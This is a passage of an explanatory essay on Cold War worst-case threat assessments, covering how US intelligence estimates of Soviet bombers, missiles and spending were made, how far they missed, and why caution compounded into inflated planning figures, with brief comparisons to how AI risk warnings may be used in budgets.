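# Worst-case threat assessments, Cold War budgets and AI risk warnings

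## What was a worst-case threat assessment, and how did it reach a budget?

A threat assessment is a judgment of what an adversary can do, what it intends and how it would fight. During the Cold War, the main adversary of the United States was the Soviet Union, which hid its factories, bases and plans. American intelligence officers had to estimate its strength from incomplete evidence, and the armed services, Congress and the White House used these estimates in arguments over how many bombers and missiles to buy. Some estimates were far too high and others were too low. Historians still disagree about how many of the high ones were honest mistakes. A similar dispute has begun over warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), because critics suspect that the warnings help the companies and governments that want to build it faster.

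### Capabilities, intentions and doctrine

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the Central Intelligence Agency's work on the subject, Raymond Garthoff divides a threat assessment into three elements. Capabilities are the forces an adversary has or could build. Intentions are what its leaders mean to do with them. Doctrine is how they would use those forces if war came. Nearly all of the American effort went into assessing capabilities, and analysts often relied on assumptions about the other two.

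A large force is a smaller threat under a cautious government than under a reckless one. In April 1950 NSC 68, the policy paper that called for a large American military build-up, used a CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. It left out the CIA's accompanying judgment that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department had dissented from that judgment, and the CIA dropped it under pressure two months later.

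A best estimate is the outcome that the evidence makes most likely. A worst-case estimate is the most dangerous outcome that the evidence does not rule out. Either is legitimate to give a president, provided the president knows which one it is. In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, Herbert Lin explains how worst-case estimates become inflated. An analyst who looks only at capabilities leaves out the adversary's skill, and so has to assume that the adversary makes no mistakes. The analyst knows their own side much better and assumes it will perform at an average level. When the two sides are evenly matched, this method will always rate the adversary as stronger.

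According to Garthoff, nobody in Washington ever directly asked whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That decision belonged to elected leaders and their appointees, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by leaning toward the most plausible worst case. They reasoned that too low an estimate could lead to defeat, while too high an estimate would only lead to some unnecessary defense spending.

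### Who wrote the estimates

The CIA, founded in 1947, answered to the president. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own intelligence branch. For most of the 1950s, the CIA largely left the Army to count Soviet divisions, the Navy to count ships and the Air Force to count aircraft, so each service counted the Soviet forces it would have to match.

By 1948 a government task force under Ferdinand Eberstadt was already complaining about this arrangement. It called the services' estimates "subjective and biased" and objected that they treated what an enemy could do as what it meant to do. Michael Petersen (2011) recounts this in *Legacy of Ashes, Trial by Fire* as background to the founding of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). As a DIA historian, he had some reason to dwell on the services' failings, but Eberstadt's complaint is thirteen years older than the agency. Robert McNamara,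 President Kennedy's defense secretary, created the DIA in August 1961 because he wanted a single version of military intelligence instead of competing ones. According to the agency's *1960's*, it opened that October with a handful of employees in borrowed Pentagon offices.

The most authoritative document was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. Donald Steury (1996), a CIA historian, describes how the agencies reached agreement. The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, chose the general topics. Each agency sent in material on the parts it knew best. The Board of National Estimates, ten to fifteen senior officers at the CIA, many of them former academics, worked this into a draft. Officers from the other agencies, typically majors and colonels, settled most of their differences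 over the draft in a series of meetings. The agency heads then approved the text, which went out on the authority of the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and nominally headed the whole intelligence community. In 1973 Director William Colby replaced the board with specialist National Intelligence Officers and brought the other agencies into the drafting from the start.

An agency that disagreed with a passage recorded its dissent, usually in a footnote under its intelligence chief's title. For example, the main text of a February 1960 estimate said the Soviet Union was building enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The Air Force responded in a footnote that Soviet leaders wanted superiority decisive enough to coerce the United States or destroy it as a world power. Garthoff found versions of that footnote in most estimates on the subject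 over the next thirty years.

Footnotes showed readers how far the experts disagreed. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, President Eisenhower's son and aide pointed out a "three-way split" among the agencies over one bomber forecast. A footnote also gave the dissenting service an official position to quote when it argued for money.

### From an air display to an appropriation

The heavy-bomber estimate of March 1956 followed the usual route from evidence to money, but its evidence was thin. At a 1955 air display, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and Western observers thought they saw at least twenty. Under the usual assumptions about how much of a force can fly at once, twenty on display implied up to forty in all, according to CIA's later commentary, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Three Bears,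 long-range turboprop bombers, first appeared that July. The Soviet government gained most at this stage, because observers could infer a force of up to forty Bisons from ten aircraft.

On 6 March 1956 the CIA then issued an NIE, *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). It estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. An estimate two years earlier had forecast only about 100 jet heavy bombers for the same date. The drafters admitted that they lacked the intelligence for a confident forecast and had relied partly on their own view of what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

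The drafters then estimated the attack these aircraft could make. If the Soviet Union also enlarged its northern bases and mastered refueling in flight, which it had only experimented with, it could send about 815 bombers at once in 1959, and 640 might reach their target areas. That count left out any bombers that American defenses shot down. The document therefore contained a forecast of aircraft that its drafters thought likely and a forecast of an attack that depended on several further developments, and a hurried reader could take either one for "the threat."

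Air Force intelligence gained because its projections had become the view of the whole government. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, had the most to lose. Petersen writes that both services and the CIA protested against the Air Force's bomber figures. If so, they protested later, because the cover of the March 1956 estimate lists all three as concurring. Garthoff also writes that the CIA accepted the Air Force projections at first and lowered them afterwards.

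A requirement is the number of weapons a military service says it needs to meet a projected threat. In June 1956 the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1956) reported that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force under General Curtis LeMay, had run war exercises to find out how much more strength it needed to offset Soviet gains. The command had therefore worked out how many bombers it should itself receive.

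A service then had to get its requirement into the president's budget request. The Air Force was most likely to lose at this stage, because the defense secretary weighed its claims against those of the Army and Navy and against the president's total. President Eisenhower's defense budget for the coming year was $34.9 billion. LeMay wanted $3.8 billion more and told reporters so.

Congress gave LeMay another route. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and the first secretary of the Air Force, chaired a subcommittee whose tasks included finding out whether Air Force appropriations were adequate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* (1957). Its hearings opened on 16 April 1956. Two days later the Director of Central Intelligence briefed the senators from a text titled *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956). LeMay testified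 of the Soviet Union that "from 1958 on, he is stronger than we are." The columnist Stewart Alsop told newspaper readers that the Soviets would soon have a commanding lead in intercontinental aircraft. Both remarks appear in a 2012 retrospective on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

The NIE was Top Secret, so its caveats stayed inside the government while its alarming conclusion spread freely, as a leaked figure does. The hearings helped opposition senators in an election year and hurt the administration, which could not publish the intelligence that would have answered them. *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a June 1956 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, says Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the Senate's attempt to add $1.16 billion "phony" and the Bison vastly inferior to the American B-52.

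The last step was the appropriation, Congress's vote to permit spending. The Senate voted the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration had requested, after all three services had argued publicly for their own expansion, as another report in Papers Past describes. The Air Force and its aircraft makers gained directly. Each taxpayer lost only a little, so few had a reason to study Soviet bomber production.

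The CIA began giving out lower Bison figures in November 1956 on the strength of U-2 photographs, according to an agency history of the spy plane that the C&E Museum reproduces. It could not reveal the source, and some members of Congress wondered whether somebody had inflated the earlier figures. In January 1957, *We’re Heading for A 110-Wing Air Force*, an article in the Air Force Association's magazine, still relied on the earlier hearing testimony to argue against budget cuts.

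### Threat inflation and honest error

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as greater than the evidence available at the time supports, so an error that shows up only in hindsight does not count. Lin instead compares the assessment with the actual threat, so every overestimate would count as inflation, even one caused by a staged air display. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, whose definition Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes, compare it with what "a disinterested analysis would justify." Their definition is harder to apply, because someone has to reconstruct what a disinterested analyst would have known, but it does not accuse people of inflating a threat when they were deceived.

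*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004), a study of the American case for invading Iraq, lists four signs of threat inflation. The claims may go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. They may assume the worst case on one question after another, even where the questions have little to do with each other. Officials may accept alarming reports on weaker evidence than reassuring ones. Or the argument may be circular, as when the Bush administration used Saddam Hussein's supposed hostility to prove that he had weapons, and the weapons to prove his hostility. Kaufmann distinguishes these signs from "ordinary conservatism," the caution that any careful analyst shows.

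People can exaggerate a threat without lying. A chapter on the politics of threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling stories of skiers who died in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but the warning still misleads because it leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope. A worst-case estimate likewise inflates a threat when someone passes it on without its probability.

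Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations for threat inflation into four families: realism, which starts from power and rivalry between states; domestic politics; psychology; and constructivism, which looks at the shared ideas that make something count as a threat. The Cato chapter favors domestic politics and argues that leaders mislead on purpose more often than they misperceive. It also considers the hopeful possibility that rival services will correct each other to protect their own budgets. The bomber estimate offers little support for this, since the Army and Navy signed it and much of the correction came from photographs.

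Cato's writers favor a smaller American military role abroad, and most of their examples are of exaggerated threats, though *High Anxiety* concedes that Europe underestimated Hitler at grave cost. Brett Rosenberg's *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025) describes appeals to fear as a tradition in both American parties, with rewards as well as risks, and uses China and climate change as its cases.

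### Three tests

People who accuse an official of inflating a threat often run three questions together:

1. Was the estimate wrong on the evidence of the time?
2. Did anyone use it to argue for money?
3. Did spending change because of it?

On the evidence of 1956, the bomber estimate looks more like honest error than inflation, because the agencies had seen a deceptive display and wrote down their doubts. CIA analysts also later questioned their own forecast, reporting in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* that Soviet production had "again lagged behind our estimates". LeMay's statement to the senators, which had no caveat, comes closer to inflation. Claims about intentions are harder to check than counts of aircraft. An article from NDU Press (2016), the National Defense University's publisher, suggests testing them by trying to make the case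 that the other state is not aggressive and seeing how much evidence supports it.

Hearings and news reports show how worst-case assessments were used, but they do not prove bad faith, since a general who sincerely feared Soviet bombers would have asked for the same money.

Spending is the hardest of the three to settle. Congress added money after the hearings, but Wilson had already raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20 shortly before the Air Force made its case at them, according to TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*. In 1957 he cut the goal to 15, saying that US intelligence had overrated Soviet output. An appropriation only permits the government to spend. To show that an estimate changed anything, a historian has to know what the government planned before it, what it bought afterwards, and what other pressures favored the same change.

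Warnings about AI raise the same three questions, partly because some of the companies that issue them also build the systems. The evidence is thin here too. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the risks of the most advanced AI, argues that nobody can yet list all the relevant dangers, let alone assign them probabilities, and proposes that analysts construct catastrophic scenarios systematically. Such scenarios may be the best tool available, but their caveats can be lost before they reach a budget as easily as a bomber forecast's were.

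## How wrong were the Cold War estimates, and in which direction?

Knowing how far the estimates missed helps in judging whether anyone inflated the Soviet threat. The US government has declassified many of them, and Garthoff compared the forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union went on to build. Some of the errors were enormous, and not all were overestimates.

Many of the best-known estimates were ceilings, which usually end up above the outcome, so judging them fairly takes some care. When the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union might have "up to" 500 missiles, they meant the most it could manage. Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, describes how Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told a House committee in January 1960 that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability". The Defense Department began to give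 probable numbers only then. A stricter test is whether the outcome fell inside the range the agencies gave, and on that test some of the low estimates look worse than the famous high ones.

The agencies were also much better at counting existing Soviet forces than at forecasting future ones. From the early 1960s they had satellite photographs of Soviet bases, and Garthoff judges their counts from that point to be generally accurate. Their forecasts, usually for five years ahead, stayed poor. Budgets had to rely on these forecasts because bombers take years to arrive after they are ordered.

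### Bombers and the first intercontinental missiles

The agencies' March 1956 forecast of 700 Soviet heavy bombers was one of several that were too high. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) cites a 1955 forecast of nearly 800 by 1960. The Soviet Union never had more than about 150, plus some 50 fitted out as tankers. The tanker forecasts were further off. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 tankers by 1959, and in 1956 they still expected 350 to 400 by 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union acquired about 70 at most.

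Between 1954 and March 1957, the agencies predicted that the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) would enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, the agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. In December, with more evidence than they had in March, they made a much worse forecast of 100 deployed missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four.

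US intelligence agencies were slow to lower their forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. According to Thielmann, the CIA predicted in early 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 36 missiles by the end of that year, when it had two. In August 1960 the agencies forecast up to 700 by mid-1963, and as late as June 1961 they forecast up to 400 by mid-1964. Satellite photographs then showed that Soviet leaders had put only a handful of their bulky first missile into service and were waiting for a better one. The supposed "missile gap," which John Kennedy had made an issue in the 1960 election, disappeared within months of his taking office.

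The table compares some of the forecasts with the outcomes. The figures come from Garthoff, except for the replacement rate, which comes from a 1989 CIA review.

| What the agencies forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (1955–57) | 700–800 | About 150 | Too high |
| Aerial tankers (1954) | 850 by 1959 | About 70 at most | Too high |
| Medium jet bombers (1954–57) | About 700 by 1958 | More than twice that by 1960 | Too low |
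| ICBM launchers (December 1957) | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| ICBM launchers, Air Force figure (December 1960) | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 | Too high |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers (1960) | 250 by mid-1961, then steady | 709 at the peak | Too low |
| ICBM launchers (October 1964) | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low |
| ICBM launchers (October 1965) | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 | Too low |
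| Missile-defense launchers (late 1960s) | Up to 7,000 | 100 allowed by treaty | Too high, though a treaty intervened |
| New heavy bomber (1972) | In service in 1978 | 1988 | Ten years early |
| Share of intercontinental missiles and bombers replaced, 1975–85 (1975) | Over 90% | Under 60% | Too high |

### The forces they missed

While American analysts were looking for hundreds of long-range bombers, the Soviet Union was building a large force of shorter-range ones. The analysts expected it to stop at about 700 medium jet bombers, but it built more than twice as many. They then made the same mistake with missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. Throughout 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for these missiles and would stop there. They raised the forecast to 275–300 in June 1961, to 350–450 in September and to 550–650 the following July. In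 March 1963 they settled on 700–750, which was correct, but by then about 600 launchers were complete and 75 more were under construction. American estimates in these years exaggerated the danger to the United States and understated the danger to its allies.

Estimates of Soviet manpower were wrong in both directions because they hardly changed. They stayed between 4 and 4.5 million men through the early and middle 1950s. The real figure rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell back to around 4 million by the end of the decade. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he had 3,624,000 men under arms and would cut them by a third. The agencies' estimate was 4,325,000. When CIA analysts pressed the military services to justify their numbers in detail, the services often could not, and in May all of them agreed that Khrushchev's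 figure was "substantially correct," though he was exaggerating his missile force in the same period.

The longest run of low estimates began in 1963, just after the missile gap had collapsed. Each October from 1963 to 1966, the agencies forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have some years later, and each time the actual number exceeded the top of their range. They raised the forecasts, but never by enough. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, in 1965 they expected 500 to 800 by the same date, and in 1966 they expected 800 to 1,100 by mid-1971. The Soviet Union already had 1,371 in 1970. That year the agencies widened their range to between 1,350 and 2,100, which contained the eventual figure of 1,601, but Garthoff thinks a range that broad was of little use.

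### Which service came closest

During the missile gap, Air Force intelligence consistently gave the highest estimates. In December 1960 it forecast up to 950 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964 and 1,200 a year later. In June 1961 it still expected up to 1,450 by mid-1966. The Soviet force stood at 209 from 1963 to 1965 and did not reach 1,450 until 1971. Intelligence officers at the State Department and the Joint Staff gave estimates nearly as high, and the CIA's were somewhere in the upper middle of the range. The Army and Navy consistently gave lower estimates, which were closer to the truth.

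The services also read the same evidence differently. When Soviet ICBM testing stopped for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, Army, Navy and CIA analysts concluded that the missile had problems. The Air Force argued that the Soviet Union had fixed any problems and was already deploying the missile. Garthoff attributes most of the missile-gap error to missing information, but he thinks the Air Force misread the information it had.

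The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and had no reason to want a large Soviet missile force on paper, so their lower estimates don't prove that they had better analysts. On their own subjects, they tended to overestimate. Military intelligence offices introduced most of the smaller errors of the 1950s, including large overestimates of submarine growth and of a Soviet aircraft carrier force. In 1960, when the CIA asked each service to recount the manpower of its Soviet counterpart, the new total was even higher than the old one.

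The Air Force came closest to the truth in the 1960s. Its dissenting forecast in 1964 was 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by 1970, which was far too low but better than the agreed forecast. In 1966 it correctly noted that the Soviets wanted at least to match the United States in numbers. An agency that always estimates high will come closest whenever the others are too low, so these successes are weak evidence of good judgment.

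### Wohlstetter's case for underestimation

In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had made his name at the RAND Corporation, attacked the common belief that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and then raced against the exaggerated threat. He compared American predictions from the 1960s with later Soviet deployments and found that the predictions had been systematically too low. He also disputed that the United States was racing at all, since the number of its strategic nuclear weapons had been falling.

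Gregory Jones, who prepared many of the figures for Wohlstetter's articles, defended the articles in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). He says Wohlstetter wanted to base policy on data, did not claim that the United States was spending too little, and favored cutting both sides to equal lower totals. In the same exchange, Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather Paul C. Warnke answered Wohlstetter in 1975, replies that Wohlstetter chose his measure selectively. He argues that counting missiles left out the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the number carrying several warheads, both of which the Johnson and Nixon administrations had regularly overestimated. Counting missiles also hid the American lead in warheads, in his view.

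Wohlstetter was right about the missile forecasts. Garthoff, who thinks the Soviet threat was generally overstated, gives the same low forecasts for the same years. But Wohlstetter's conclusion depends heavily on starting the count in the early 1960s. Starting in 1957 would include the worst overestimates of the Cold War. Warnke was also right about warheads. The United States began fitting its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each strike a different target, about five years before the Soviet Union did. In 1980 it had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Warnke's point about accuracy is weaker, because Garthoff finds that American analysts in the early 1970s rated Soviet missiles as less accurate than they were. The overestimates came later, between 1977 and 1980.

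The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, accepted part of Wohlstetter's case, agreeing that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. He still thought the public had some reason to use it, since each government followed the other's weapons programs with almost desperate attention.

### How the agencies marked their own work

*The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, a review for the CIA by Robert Hewitt and two colleagues, appeared in February 1976 and covered the estimates of 1966 to 1975. Months later, an outside panel called Team B attacked the estimates as too complacent.

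Hewitt's team found that the agencies were good at spotting a new weapon and working out what it could do, usually well before it entered service. But analysts gave one submarine missile a range of 3,100 nautical miles until the Soviet Union flew it 4,200 in late 1972, because they had misjudged how full its fuel tanks were in earlier tests. The agencies were worse at forecasting the size of forces. The reviewers confirmed that the estimates had underestimated the scale of the build-up in ICBMs and missile submarines. They thought the estimators had given too much weight to the difficulties the Soviets faced in catching up with the United States, and had underrated how strongly the Soviet military would press to keep building. The estimators overestimated missile defenses, which they had expected to spread well beyond Moscow.

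The reviewers could not look inside Soviet missile silos, so on several questions they compared old estimates with what the agencies believed in 1976. They concluded that past estimates had predicted highly accurate Soviet missiles too early, "if the current estimates are correct." Garthoff's later evidence suggests that estimates of accuracy in the early 1970s were too low, so the reviewers may have judged the old forecasts against wrong estimates.

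The CIA issued the second review, *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, internally in April 1989. It drew on a longer record than the first, comparing the annual projections with the forces that actually appeared and checking the predicted entry dates of 17 weapon systems. The agencies had dated ten of the systems too early, six correctly and one too late.

The agencies forecast the total number of missiles and bombers fairly accurately in the 1970s, because the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1972 fixed the numbers of missile launchers and the analysts assumed that Moscow would keep to it. Their warhead totals up to 1977 also looked accurate, but in the middle of the decade this was partly luck, because two mistakes roughly canceled out. They expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they actually did, and they expected the Soviet Union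 to replace its old missiles much faster than it did.

Garthoff reports that in every year from 1978 to 1985 the Soviet Union had fewer warheads than even the lowest figure in the estimate. This was a more serious failure than the missile-gap forecasts, in which the agencies gave the high number as a ceiling. Some projections overstated Soviet forces even more. One put Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). In 1990 the Soviet Union had 10,700 strategic warheads of all kinds, including those on submarines and bombers.

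Every estimate from 1974 to 1986 went wrong by overstating how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its forces, even in the "low" projections. The analysts had used the rapid missile-building of the late 1960s as a guide, but the Soviet Union never built at that speed again. It also slowed some programs to stay within arms-control limits, and others ran into technical problems. In 1985 the agencies forecast that virtually the whole ICBM force would be new within ten years. By the time of the review, more than a third of that period had passed and about 10 percent of the force was new.

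By 1982, CIA analysts had noticed that each weapon program in the projections looked reasonable alone, but that together the programs would have required a massive and unlikely increase in Soviet spending. Nobody could say which programs to drop, so they all stayed in. By 1986 the analysts had a method that ran thousands of simulations to bring the total down to something more likely. Their office director proposed a footnote explaining the problem, but it did not make it into that year's estimate. The 1989 reviewers recommended comparing each new estimate with all the projections of the previous ten years. They warned that analysts who check only against the last estimate can make small corrections without noticing that they are always correcting in the same direction.

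### The estimates of Soviet spending

Western experts did not believe the single figure that the Soviet government published for its defense budget each year. In 1983 it was $22.8 billion, and according to Time's *The Soviets*, the experts thought the true amount was about ten times that. CIA analysts therefore had to count the Soviet forces and estimate their cost, and the result depended on whose prices they used. CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts the same spending at 8 percent of Soviet national output in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices. A dollar estimate prices a Soviet conscript at an American soldier's pay, which makes a large conscript army look very expensive.

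In the mid-1970s, critics argued that the CIA's ruble figure was too low. A U.S. Department of Defense paper (1975) put the defense share at 10 to 20 percent of Soviet output, against 6 to 8 percent in past CIA studies. The CIA had obtained secret cost data, some of it on shipbuilding, that did not match its own prices. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of total spending. As *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* points out, it also doubled the share that went on weapons and construction, from about 20 to about 40 percent. Together, the two changes roughly quadrupled the estimate for weapons and construction.

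The revision raised the estimated ruble cost of Soviet weapons without raising the estimated number of weapons. The new figure could mean that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice more for military power than anyone had thought, or that their factories were less efficient, and probably both were true. According to CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, the agency's later ruble studies put the share at 11 to 13 percent and spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year. Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* said the growth rate might be too low and cited William T. Lee, an expert on Soviet budgets, who estimated it at 8 to 10 percent.

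The CIA's estimate of growth in Soviet defense spending turned out to be too high. In June 1982, CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending* (1982), a memo on the director's letterhead, observed that agency papers kept projecting defense growth of 4 percent a year while expecting the economy to grow by only 2 percent. At those rates, defense would rise from 14 percent of the economy to 17 percent within ten years. Later in 1982, CIA analysts concluded that spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all, and they told Congress the following year. Growth of 4.5 percent a year would have raised Soviet spending by 30 percent over the six years from 1976, whereas growth of 2 percent raised it by 13 percent.

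The Defense Intelligence Agency eventually accepted the slower overall rate. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that it and the CIA also came to agree that the slowdown had begun in 1974, two years earlier than they had believed. They still disagreed about how fast weapons purchases were growing. The CIA estimated 1 percent a year for all purchases, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 3 to 4 percent but looked at only 350 major weapons.

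The CIA's estimates that defense took 15 to 17 percent of the Soviet economy were probably too low even after the big revision, as Garthoff says, though he adds that planners set Soviet prices so arbitrarily that even Soviet leaders did not know the true cost. Marc Trachtenberg quotes a critic who charged in 1990 that the United States had "hugely overestimated" the Soviet economy for forty years. If so, the same military spending was a larger share of a smaller economy. An American reading these figures in 1980 would have overestimated both how fast the Soviet military effort was growing and how easily the Soviet Union could afford it.

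### Direction by period and weapon

The agencies most often overestimated the weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those aimed at Europe and Asia. They overestimated heavy bombers most consistently. They forecast too many in the 1950s, in the 1970s expected a replacement ten years too early, and in December 1988 predicted 80 to 120 of the new Blackjack bombers by the late 1990s. Three years later they cut that forecast to about 40. The main exception was the ICBM force, which they overestimated from 1957 to 1961 but underestimated from 1963 to 1968. After 1972 they estimated the number of launchers correctly but overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would improve the missiles in them. They were also slow to grasp the size of the secret Soviet biological weapons program, which satellites could not measure.

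Garthoff concludes that the agencies generally overstated the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War, with the notable exception of the ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968. Richard Betts, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's chapter, called the record generally good. He gave most credit to the day-to-day reporting, while Garthoff mostly criticizes the forecasts, so their judgments conflict less than they seem to.

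Estimates of Soviet intentions alternated between alarm and calm. In November 1950 the agencies warned of a "grave danger of war" that would last through 1954 and peak around 1952. Their estimates were calmer by the end of the decade, and in September 1962 they jointly and wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba. Alarm returned in the late 1970s and lasted in the agreed estimates almost until the end of the Cold War. On 1 December 1988 the agencies reported no convincing evidence that Mikhail Gorbachev was changing the Soviet approach to fighting a nuclear war. According to the text released by the CIA, they expected the Soviet Union to modernize all its intercontinental nuclear forces extensively over the following decade. Less than a week later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw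 six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

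## Why did estimates lean toward the worst case?

A forecast can be too high because the forecaster chose to err on that side. Garthoff found among American estimators the view that underestimating was far more dangerous than overestimating. That is an argument for buying insurance, and simple arithmetic shows how much insurance it justifies.

### The insurance argument

Suppose that each Soviet missile the United States fails to prepare for does k times as much harm as each missile it prepares for needlessly. Let F be the probability that the Soviet force is no larger than the one in the current plan. Preparing for one more missile then does one unit of harm with probability F and prevents k units with probability 1 − F. The planner should keep adding missiles to the plan until the expected harm done equals the expected harm prevented, when F = k(1 − F), or F = k/(k + 1). If both errors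 are equally harmful, k is 1 and the best planning figure is the median, which the true number is as likely to exceed as not. If a shortfall is nine times as harmful as an excess of the same size, the best figure is the 90th percentile, which the true number has a one in ten chance of exceeding.

Suppose the best estimate is about 100 Soviet missiles, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 300. If preparing for one missile too few does nine times as much harm as preparing for one too many, the planner should prepare for 300. But an officer who tells a Senate committee that the Soviet Union will have 300 missiles is inflating the threat, because he is presenting a planning figure as a best estimate. The senators cannot tell from the number alone which of the two it is.

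A planning figure set correctly at the 90th percentile will be too high nine times in ten, so historians should not treat a run of ceilings that were too high as proof of bias. The wish to insure against a danger cannot explain every overestimate, though. The low ends of the warhead forecasts of 1978 to 1985 were also too high, and planners would have no reason to raise the low end as insurance.

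The result depends heavily on k, which is hard to measure. Someone who thinks a shortfall means national destruction could set k at 999 and plan for the 99.9th percentile, where the evidence offers almost no guidance. The rule also assumes that the Soviet force will be the same size whatever the United States does. If Soviet leaders built more in reply, the extra American forces would increase the danger they were meant to guard against. Garthoff writes that estimators almost never allowed for such a response.

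### How caution compounds

Analysts estimate a future missile force by multiplying several uncertain numbers, such as the number of factories, the monthly output of each, the months of production, the share of missiles fit to deploy and the number of warheads on each missile. If they pick a cautious value for each, the result is much more cautious than any single value.

Suppose the five factors are independent and lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that each logarithm has a standard deviation of σ. The 90th percentile of each factor then lies 1.28σ above its median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so a cautious total that uses the 90th percentile for every factor lies 5 × 1.28σ = 6.41σ above the median total. But the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × σ = 2.24σ, because some factors will come out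 high and others low. The cautious total is therefore 6.41/2.24 = 2.87 standard deviations above the median, and the true value will exceed it about once in 480 cases, rather than the one in ten the analyst intended.

Choosing a cautious value for every factor can greatly inflate the total. If an estimate multiplies five factors, and the 90th percentile of each is twice its median, then using all five 90th percentiles gives a total 32 times the median total. The true 90th percentile of the total is only 4.7 times the median. To reach it, the analyst would need to set each factor at about its 72nd percentile.

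The chance of exceeding the cautious total depends a good deal on whether the five factors are independent. A single wrong belief about Soviet plans could push several of them the same way. If all five always moved together, the actual total would exceed the cautious total one time in ten, as the analyst intended. With a correlation of one half between every pair, it would do so about one time in twenty.

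Regulators of toxic chemicals have the same problem, which risk analysts call compounded conservatism. To estimate the danger from a polluted well, an agency may combine a high concentration of the chemical, a heavy daily intake, a lifetime at one address and a high estimate of how poisonous the chemical is. Each choice is a sensible precaution, but together they may overstate the danger to any real person. The usual remedy is to use the full range of values for each factor in the calculation and apply the margin of safety once, at the end.

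More than one person could add a safety margin to the same estimate. An intelligence officer might pass on a figure that was already high, and a planner who took it for a best estimate would then add a second margin. George Rathjens, who had headed a division that evaluated weapons systems, gave an example of accumulated caution in a talk that IEEE Spectrum (1969) printed. The Soviet Union had 67 missiles around Moscow to intercept incoming warheads. Even if every one worked, the United States could use them up with 67 warheads, fewer than half the number it planned to put on a single Poseidon submarine. Rathjens estimated that this would cost about $100 million. The United States was instead converting 31 submarines and refitting many of its land-based missiles, at a cost of many billions.

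Rathjens called this an overreaction by a factor of about a hundred. His comparison is somewhat unfair because, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the talk, American planners also feared that the Soviet Union would extend the defense to the whole country. But that fear was another cautious assumption, in addition to the assumption that the interceptors would work.

### How many Minuteman missiles would survive?

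Rathjens also took part in the best-known dispute over worst-case assumptions. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles to protect the country's 1,000 Minuteman ICBM silos. Administration officials said the Soviet Union might build 50 of its large SS-9 missiles a year and have 420 by the mid-1970s. With three independently aimed warheads on each, it could aim 1,260 warheads at the silos. Wohlstetter, the strategist who later argued that the agencies had underestimated Soviet forces, calculated that about 5 percent of the Minuteman force would survive such an attack, while Rathjens thought 25 percent or more would.

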